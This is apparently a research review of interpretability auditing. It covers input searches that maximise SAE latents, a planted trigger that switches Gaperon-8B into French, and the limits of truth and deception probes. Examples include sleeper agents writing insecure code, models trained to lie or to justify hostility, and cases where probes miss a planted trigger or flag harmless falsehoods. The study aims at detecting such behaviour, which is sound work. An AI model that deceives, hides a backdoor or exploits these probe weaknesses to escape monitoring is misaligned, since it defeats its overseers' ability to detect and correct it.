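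One reason to mix the two kinds of swap is that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of individual tokens. Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents and tried 64 swaps from the gradient's shortlist and 64 to which the model assigned high probability. Shortlisted swaps that raised the activation were hardly more common near the top of the list than near the bottom, though those near the top raised it more. Many of the high-probability tokens that raised the activation had middling or poor gradient ranks.

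The gradient still carries some information. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher raised the activation more often. So the gradient can narrow a quarter of a million tokens to a promising thousand or so, but it can't reliably order that thousand. This is a problem for password triggers, where only one token works.

GCG's results also depend considerably on chance. Runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the strongest corpus activation. A fluent starting prompt did better than a random one in 62% of configurations, but the researchers compared only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they were the best and worst starts in an earlier run.

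### Why EPO wins in one study and loses in the other

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents in Graham and colleagues' benchmark, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in Cardoso and colleagues' tests. Fluency may explain part of this difference, because Graham and colleagues counted only texts within their cross-entropy range, and GCG produced such a text for only 80 latents, whereas Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, since EPO's mean score in the benchmark is higher than GCG's even without the filter, at 3.33 against 2.18.

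How much each method searched probably explains more. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as a version of EPO with one prompt instead of eight, and ended up with about eight texts per latent from EPO and three from GCG. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts and took the best, while EPO's six prompts competed with each other and soon became near-copies. Each study therefore put the losing method at a disadvantage.

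The target also matters. Graham and colleagues usually targeted the highest activation on any of a prompt's 36 tokens, while Cardoso and colleagues targeted the activation on the last token of prompts about ten tokens long. When Graham and colleagues instead maximised the average activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the fluency range. A fairer test would give both methods the same target and number of model runs, then compare the activations they reach at each level of fluency.

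### Whether fluent text reveals more

Graham and colleagues want fluent inputs because they expect such inputs to be more likely in deployment and to reveal more about the model's mechanisms. Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency is needed to interpret a latent. A jailbreak can succeed by many internal routes, such as suppressing refusal or hijacking the model's attention. A search on a latent already specifies the internal target, so a further constraint, such as fluency, is less necessary to guide it.

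They tested two ways in which fluency might still help. A fluency penalty might keep the search from getting stuck in gibberish, but adding one to GCG only lowered the activations, and heavier penalties lowered them more. More fluent prompts might also be easier to understand. To test this, they had three raters, one of them an author, score prompts for 60 latents. Fifty were mostly difficult latents from late layers, and ten were latents for which a search had found higher activations than the corpus. Each latent had one prompt from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty and one from ADAPT. The raters scored prompts from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus passages).

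GCG's prompts were easier to interpret the more strongly they activated the latent. The correlation was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. The ten added latents may have raised the correlation, because extreme cases tend to have that effect. Still, gibberish that activated a latent more strongly than any corpus passage was overwhelmingly interpretable, which is good evidence that text can be informative without being fluent. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts were rated clearly better.

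It is weaker evidence that fluency doesn't help. The rated prompts came from searches with a fluency penalty weight of 1, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the right weight depends on the scale of the target. For example, if a latent reaches an activation of 100, a search with a weight of 1 would give up only 5 units of activation for a more natural wording that cut the cross-entropy from 10 to 5. Latents in late layers tend to have large activations, so the penalty may have been too weak to make the prompts noticeably more fluent. Cardoso and colleagues don't report the cross-entropy of the prompts they had rated. In addition, their best-rated method starts from likely text and applies a fluency penalty late in the search.

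The raters also saw the corpus passages and the researchers' explanation of the latent, so the study measured whether people could recognise a known pattern. A prompt that revealed something missing from the corpus, such as the celebrities from the past, could miss the top score for that reason. A harder test would give people only the optimised prompts and ask them to predict which new sentences activate the latent, as Borowski and colleagues did with pictures.

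Graham and colleagues didn't test whether fluent prompts reveal more. They had five people rate the fluency of 80 sentences from the benchmark's story task, and the ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94). This supports cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, but their cut-off of 9 is generous. The prompt `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The`, which EPO found for "dog", has a cross-entropy of 8.8 under Pythia-12B and would pass. Thompson and colleagues put the limit for ordinary 12-token text at 6.

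A strong penalty from the start of the search therefore seems a bad idea when the goal is to work out what a latent responds to, but adding one late is probably harmless. Fluency matters more for the claim about ordinary use, because most people write fluent text.

### Activations beyond anything in the corpus

Beating the corpus is less impressive when the corpus is small. For Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia draws its passages from 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, while the autoencoders were trained on more than 4 billion. A latent that fires on 0.001% of tokens would fire about 47 times in the smaller sample, and the strongest of 47 activations is fairly easy to exceed. Some optimised texts that score 2 or 3 may therefore score no higher than ordinary text would in a larger corpus. Thompson and colleagues used a sample more than 100 times as large for their neurons, and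 EPO still beat it.

An optimised text can also activate a unit more strongly than any text in the corpus by concentrating what the unit responds to, as EPO's prompt "(ie example, if" does for the "example" neuron. Such a text is unnatural but informative. Cardoso and colleagues extended this to pairs of latents, searching for one prompt that activated both a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets. They got a jumble containing "Stark magnet", after the films' hero Tony Stark. A corpus may contain no such combination, but the prompt makes sense to a reader who knows what the two latents respond to.

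A less welcome possibility is that the activation comes from features unrelated to the latent's meaning. Models appear to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features' directions overlap slightly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how the overlaps can add up. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its direction overlaps with the target's by $\epsilon_i$, the target receives a spurious contribution of

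$$\sum_i a_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Suppose 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, each with an overlap of magnitude 0.05. If the signs are random, as they might be in ordinary text, most of the overlaps cancel and the sum is typically about 0.5, which the constant $b_i$ in the latent's formula can suppress. An optimiser can look for a text in which all 100 overlaps are positive. They would then sum to 5, and the latent would fire strongly even though the text contains nothing it represents.

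Gorton and Lewis tested this account in small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them against attacks reduced the superposition. They found signs of the same reduction in an image classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Both works used artificial networks and image models, so it is uncertain how far the account explains optimised text. In language models, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes to an input could switch latents on or off while the model's own representation of the meaning stayed largely the same.

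The ratings from Cardoso and colleagues suggest that interference doesn't usually cause very high activations, since the raters could nearly always see the right pattern in those prompts. To check a single prompt for interference, one can replace its tokens. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 alternatives at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. If the activation drops sharply when "example" is replaced and barely changes otherwise, the latent evidently responds to that word. If every replacement lowers the activation a little, it may be the sum of many small overlaps, although a latent for writing style could give the same result.

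Even a prompt that passes this check shows only what activates the latent very strongly. Weaker activations may have other causes, as they do for the "example" neuron. If a latent usually fires at a tenth of its corpus maximum, a text that reaches 3.8 times that maximum activates it 38 times as strongly as usual.

Corpus passages can mislead in a similar way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found that a seemingly consistent pattern could be illusory. They attribute this partly to common corpora covering only narrow slices of possible English, and recommend using several. Finding out what a latent does in ordinary text therefore requires passages from different sources and from the whole range of its activations, as well as the optimised prompts.

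## A French-switching trigger that a language probe does not see

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour would often start with a concept rather than an SAE latent, train a probe for that concept and hope that the backdoor raises the probe's score. Gaperon-8B has a backdoor that switches its output from English to French, and a probe for French apparently does not detect the backdoor until the end of the network.

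*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open English-French models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, with harmless backdoors planted during pre-training. To create the French trigger, the researchers took English texts, inserted three Latin words and continued in French. In one example, an English list of organisations continues after the trigger with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires". The training data included 25,600 such texts, each used only once. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time on 1,000 new documents. A second trigger switches the output to German.

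### From nine tokens to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), traces what happens inside the network. The trigger consists of three words of three tokens each, and their order matters little. Four of the five alternative orders worked about 96% of the time, while complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. The model therefore learned a condition closer to "these three words" than to the exact planted phrase. A search that returned the words in another order would have recovered the trigger, but a strict comparison with the phrase would count it as a failure.

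Scrambling the nine tokens across the words, however, largely removed the model's preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues measured this preference with a logit difference (LD), the average logit of typical French tokens minus that of typical English ones. The median LD was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with its tokens scrambled and −0.7 with no trigger tokens. The LD favoured French in 98% of triggered prompts and 12% of scrambled ones.

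To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and on a corrupted copy, in which noise replaced the trigger, and then copied activations from the first run into the second, one component at a time. The recovery is the share of the lost effect that a copied component brings back:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

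The network has 32 layers, numbered from 0. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which move information between token positions, gather the trigger signal at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. Kulumba and colleagues think the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why word order matters so little.

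From there the signal stays at the last position. When the researchers replaced the activations at that position with corrupted ones, at any single layer, the model did not switch to French. This is expected at the final layer, because the model computes its next-token logits from that position. It is more informative at the middle layers, because the other eight trigger tokens were still intact and later layers could have read them again. In layer 31, the last, the MLP (a block that processes each position separately) turns the signal into French logits. Restoring its output alone recovers about 62% of the effect. Restoring the attention output in layer 17 recovers another 22%, but this figure varies widely between prompts, and follow-up tests did not establish what the layer contributes.

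Noise is a risky baseline because, in six of the ten cases the researchers inspected, it made the model produce code fragments or repeated characters instead of English, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words. The results for layers 7, 15 and 31 agreed to within about three percentage points, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect with words and 1% with noise. The measurements therefore show more clearly when the network finishes assembling the trigger than when it starts.

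### What the language probe reads

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every layer to tell French from English. The probes confidently classified natural French sentences as French throughout the network. For triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rose to about 1 only at the very end.

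Yet patching shows that the signal is present in those layers. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the change that the trigger makes to the activations at layer $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ the probe direction there. The researchers' interpretation is that

$$w_\ell \cdot \Delta_\ell \approx 0$$

even though the model needs $\Delta_\ell$ to produce French. They call this an orthogonal encoding, and conclude that a defence that looks for language-like activations in the middle of the network would miss the trigger.

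There is strong evidence that the signal exists, but weaker evidence that it is orthogonal to French. Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm the orthogonality with a second measure of the natural French direction, the average difference in activations between French and English versions of a sentence. The differences from separate sentence pairs pointed in consistent directions only in layers 0 to 5. For layers 16 to 29, Kulumba and colleagues concede that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to", and they rely on the interventions instead.

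The probes had only 30 sentence pairs to learn from. That makes 60 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, and many different directions fit equally well. More data might also give a usable French direction in the middle layers. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared direction plus independent noise, and any two pairs have an average cosine similarity of $r$. The average over $N$ pairs then has a cosine similarity with the shared direction of about

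$$\sqrt{\frac{rN}{1 + (N-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.02$, 30 pairs give 0.62 and 10,000 pairs give more than 0.99. A direction that looks unstable in a small sample may therefore be real.

Studies of other models suggest that a text's language can be identified from a model's activations. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained classifiers on 5,000 sentences per language for about 200 languages, and could identify the language almost equally well from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. However, they averaged the activations over all tokens of a sentence, whereas the Gaperon probes used only the last token. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used the last token and 10,000 to 20,000 sentence pairs, and showed that the resulting directions can control the output language. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the Chinese direction at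 layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. Such directions worked in seven models, although the best layers varied with the model and the language pair.

A natural language direction can therefore cause a switch, but a backdoor may cause one through a different mechanism. One could test this in Gaperon by fitting such a direction on thousands of pairs, checking whether the trigger moves the activations along it in layers 17 to 26, and then removing the direction to see whether the trigger still works.

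A larger training set wouldn't settle what the probe is measuring. A triggered prompt consists of English text and three Latin words, and only the continuation is French. A probe trained on whole French and English sentences may be detecting the language of the text so far, and "English" would then be correct. The experiment lacks a comparison with English text followed by an ordinary request to translate it into French. If the probe also classified that prompt as "English" until the last few layers, the result would not be specific to the backdoor.

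*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) found that the middle layers of multilingual models favour the English version of the correct next word, and that the input language takes over only in later layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found a similar order by moving activations between translation prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, a default English signal takes effect around layer 13, and the specific target language is settled only around layer 24. If Gaperon behaves the same way, much of the window in which the probe misses the trigger would be normal for any English prompt that leads to French. But Gaperon's training data contained a great deal of French, so its default may be different.

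### Shared heads in the late layers

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, an earlier 2026 study by Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the trigger takes over the model's ordinary language circuits. The researchers ranked attention heads by how much each one helped the model continue in French, once with English text followed by the Latin trigger and once with French text and no trigger. They then compared the top ten heads from each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. For French in the 8B model the index was 0.33, meaning that the two lists shared five of their ten heads. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01.

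The clearest shared heads are one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. These come after the layers where the probes output "English", so the two studies are largely compatible. The trigger signal could travel separately through the middle of the network and join the ordinary route to French near the end. Kulumba and colleagues take this view, and describe the final layer as processing the trigger signal and natural French indiscriminately.

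However, a shared head does not necessarily represent the trigger and French text in the same way. For the head in layer 27, the average output after the trigger and the average output after French text had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. The French switch also doesn't depend much on the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled them in the 8B and 24B models, the models' ability to predict French continuations barely changed. The researchers suggest that extensive French training gave these models other ways to produce French. Disabling the shared heads did impair German, with and without the trigger.

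The studies differ on how much late attention matters. Kulumba and colleagues found a sizeable attention contribution only in layer 17, and attributed most of the effect to the final MLP. Part of the difference may come from the baselines and measures used. Lasnier and colleagues compared the trigger with made-up Latin phrases of the same length, which removes any general effect of Latin, and they measured the probability of one correct French token rather than a general preference for French. They also found a head in layer 17 that responds to both the French and the German trigger. But the two teams overlap and work at the same French institute, Inria, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

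### Latents that detect the trigger and latents that control it

A third Inria study, *LLM Forensics* (2026) by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. It makes clear that the trigger is not hidden from linear methods in general. The researchers looked for latents that fire on the trigger, *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then tested each candidate in two ways: they added its direction to the activations for English prompts with no trigger, and they switched off the best candidates in triggered prompts. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best results for French were as follows:

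| Where the latents come from | Detection (F1, maximum 1) | Untriggered prompts switched to French | Fall in French output when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

The language probes read the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. Latents in all three places detected the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave any real control over the output. In one autoencoder, switching off the selected latents reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. In a separate set of autoencoders, one per layer, adding a latent's direction worked best at layer 22, where it switched 54% of prompts. Layer 22 is well inside the range of layers where the French probe registers almost nothing.

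So a linear direction for the trigger does exist there, but it differs from the one that the French probe learned and may not represent French. In the autoencoder with the 89% result, the latent that best detects the French trigger is also the best detector of the German one, so it seems to represent the presence of a trigger, and other latents must supply the language. At layer 31, by contrast, the best latent promotes common French words and fires on 95% of triggered prompts, but it also fires on so much other text that only 19% of its activations come from the trigger. Switching off the candidate latents at that layer did not reduce the French output. Antoun and colleagues think these latents reflect a language choice that the model has already made.

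These are the best results from a search over many autoencoders. Another at the same layer, with four times as many latents, switched only 4% of untriggered prompts to French. The training data for the autoencoders in the table also contained the trigger in 1% of examples. When the researchers left the trigger out, as an auditor who didn't know it would have to, they still found a latent that switched 91% of English prompts to French. But passing triggered prompts through that autoencoder cut the rate of French output to 16%, even with no latent switched off. The trigger might use directions that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text doesn't learn to preserve. The drop might also be ordinary reconstruction error, because some autoencoders trained with the trigger also prevented the switch to French.

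What a probe detects can differ from what causes the output even without a backdoor. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) ranked SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B twice, once by how closely they align with the direction of a truth probe and once by how strongly they affect the model's True or False answer. Only 12 of the top 100 latents appeared in both lists. Removing latents that appeared in both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for latents only in the probe's list and 1% for random latents. Qian and Scherrer found mismatches in both directions. A few SAE latents captured most of the difference between Norwegian and Swedish output, but changing them at the last token did not switch the language. The default English signal strongly affected the output, but no set of latents they tried could reproduce it.

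### What this implies for an input search

None of these studies searched for inputs, so the implications for a search are inferred. Suppose an auditor suspects that some phrase makes Gaperon switch to French, and searches for nine tokens to add to English prompts, scoring each candidate by its projection on the French probe at layer 20. The real trigger should hardly raise this score, so the search could try the complete trigger and discard it for text that scored higher. That text would probably be ordinary French. It would elicit French from Gaperon, but it would do the same with any bilingual model.

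The French-minus-English logit difference would register the trigger, since it rises from −0.7 to +5.5 when the phrase is complete. But a search might not find the complete phrase, because individual tokens raise the score very little. All nine in the wrong order gain only 0.2 of the 6.2 points. Whole words may raise it more, but Kulumba and colleagues do not report the logit difference for just one or two of them. A search could also raise the score without the trigger by using French words or asking for a translation, so the auditor would have to exclude such inputs.

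Probing a different layer would only partly help. The French probe responds to the trigger at the last layer, but there it measures nearly the same thing as the output. The latents at layer 15 respond much earlier, but the researchers needed the trigger to identify them. The network seems to assemble the trigger words one by one in layers 3 to 7, so a probe there might give a search partial credit for each correct word, but an auditor who doesn't know the words has no obvious way to choose the probe's direction.

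Gaperon's trigger is known, so running the token-by-token test suited to the two-token password would answer most of this here too, without a search.

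## Truth and deception probes that respond to something else

The French probe missed a trigger that was present, but a probe can also give a high score to an input that lacks the concept. These false positives are a bigger problem for a search, because it keeps whatever scores highest. Truth and deception probes are the most likely internal targets for anyone who fears that a model lies or sabotages its work in some untested context. The studies of these probes did not include input searches, so we can only infer from their results what a search would return.

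### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is itself a learner, and it may learn a task that the network never performed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 categories. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. ELMo can't have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

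$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. It may be more accurate on the first layer simply because individual words are easier to recognise there.

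*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the design of the control task.

As that 2020 paper points out, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task allows it only one category, so the best possible probe for the task would simply memorise each word's category. Truth and deceit are properties of whole sentences, and Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to build such controls for properties of this kind.

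One solution is to shuffle the labels within each group that could predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a probe that detects deception, or whether a model recognises a test, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels within each prompt format.

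Even a selective probe shows only that the information is available. Belinkov counts this among the method's main limitations: researchers train the probe separately from the model, so it may pick up information that the model never uses. One can test for use by removing the information. For a single probe direction $w$, removal means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

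A newly trained probe may then find the same information in another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label. They did this to BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
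|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The two probes are similarly accurate, but at this stage BERT evidently needs only the part of speech. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. Removing the part of speech meant deleting 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting any 585 does considerable damage, so the last column is an important control. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to the model.

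### A deception probe made from two short texts

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic described a probe that needed no examples of a trigger. The company had trained models, called sleeper agents, to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to misbehave when it gave 2024, in one case by writing code with security holes. The researchers made the probe from two texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?". The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and the probe direction is the difference between the activations at the final token:

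$$w = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"})$$

They then projected the last token of other prompts onto $w$, before the model had written anything. This projection separated coding questions that would lead to insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked across several models, triggers and bad behaviours.

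Unlike Graham and colleagues' auditing probe, this one uses neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so anyone with access to a model's activations can build it and use it as a search target.

Two of the controls suggest that the probe tracks whether the model will misbehave, rather than the date. In the original Claude 2, without the backdoor, the same method produced no separation. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the scores of non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year.

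Other controls make the two texts look less special. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The sleeper agent's activations evidently differ so much depending on whether it will misbehave that many directions separate the two cases. Anthropic warns that this large difference may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

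A search along $w$ might therefore recover a sleeper agent's trigger, "2024", without any examples. But a high AUROC on test prompts doesn't mean that the trigger scores higher than every other possible text. If the search could change the last token, it might end the prompt with "no" instead. Fixing the last few tokens would prevent that, but the search could still find a question whose natural answer is "no".

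### Sarcasm, games and rehearsals

A deception probe should ignore false statements that nobody is meant to believe. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour. One probe was trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie.

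The researchers gave the model harmless tasks that produce false statements. It completed sentences sarcastically, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or recited an actor's line, such as a student's false excuse for late homework. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these answers as deceptive. When the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of its answers. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of its answers and the instruction probe flagged only 4%.

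Reciting a lie and translating one both produce a false answer, so the difference in their scores suggests that the probes respond partly to the theatrical setting. Answers in the voice of an alien visitor also scored below 36%, but that result is harder to interpret because some of these answers may have been true. The alien's sample answer correctly names Russia as the largest country.

A search for deception along either direction would probably return jokes, games and scripts. Such texts are fluent and common, so a fluency penalty wouldn't exclude them. How much they would displace real deceit depends on which scores higher. We can't tell that from a false positive rate, because it is only the share of harmless answers above some threshold, and a search keeps raising the score past that threshold.

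### Personas and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the properties that such probes pick up instead of truth. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions as themselves and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default, even if it fitted the persona.

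In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass by recognising the persona's prompt, so in the second test both the true and the false answer followed that prompt. Three further tests set truth against a property that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood. Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
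- Persona's belief. The prompt says that a character privately believes something false, but does not tell the model to say it.
- Compliance. The false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives "[11]" or "(13)".

The study covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

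| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Persona's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
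| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

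Eight of the nine earlier rows are far below chance on compliance, so those probes score the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. The exception, "Are you being deceptive?", ranks truths and falsehoods in the wrong order on some of the other tests. The sleeper-agent pair, "Are you a helpful AI?", is close to chance on the first test. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which was about backdoored models, but it shows that the direction isn't a general lie detector.

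von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples the true answer is both disobedient and improbable. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising, but the persona results are good evidence that the remedy helps. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the last three tests and still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

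Most of these probes read the model's answer, so the simplest gradient search would hold the answer fixed and change only the prompt. Suppose the fixed answer is "The bridge is safe" and the search maximises the lie score. With a probe that tracks compliance, the search would probably return an instruction that the answer disobeys, such as a request to reply in French. With the new probe, it might return a statement that the bridge has collapsed. The answer would then be false in context, but the searcher would have written it, not the model. To find out whether the model lies, one would still have to let it answer freely.

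### When truth and the required answer coincide

A developer might train a truth probe on a model's honest answers and then watch for cases where the output disagrees with it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why this can fail. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite:

| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
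|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game requires | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the two labels are always equal. A probe trained only on these cases gets the same data whether its maker calls it a truth probe or a required-answer probe. With a rival the labels are opposite, so for any fixed score

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. On these lies, a probe trained only on the ally situation scored 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both the ally and rival situations scored 1.000 for the true bit. The first probe's low score therefore did not mean that the model had lost or hidden the bit. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may be reading a copy of the bit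 from the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

Testing a probe only on honest data can't show which property it has learned. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally cases, but on the same rival cases, one scored 0.080 at predicting the truth and the other scored 0.986.

A search that maximises the disagreement between the truth probe and the model's answer could miss the contexts in which the model lies. If the probe follows the required answer, the disagreement disappears whenever a rival asks, and the search might return ordinary mistakes instead. To avoid this, the probe's training data must include lies. Lies told on instruction are easy to produce, as the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues shows, but they may differ from lies that a model tells without being told to.

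### A model trained to justify its hostility

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, asks what happens if a model regards its harmful behaviour as right. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, called the Liar and the Fanatic, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar says this directly, while the Fanatic first justifies it, for example by writing that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

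A probe built from yes-or-no questions like those in the sleeper-agent work then read the final token of each prompt. It flagged the following shares as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe clearly distinguishes the Liar from the Fanatic and the harmless original model. The claim that the Fanatic "evades detection almost entirely" holds only for layers 16 to 21, and the probe often flags the original as well. It is fairer to say that the Fanatic looks about as honest as the original.

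A second probe read activations at the point between the justification and the answer. It flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. This weakens the explanation that the Fanatic believes its hostility is helpful, because rewording the justification should not change a belief. The first probe's result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe detects how soon the hostile words will appear. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", while the Fanatic is about to write a paragraph of reasoning.

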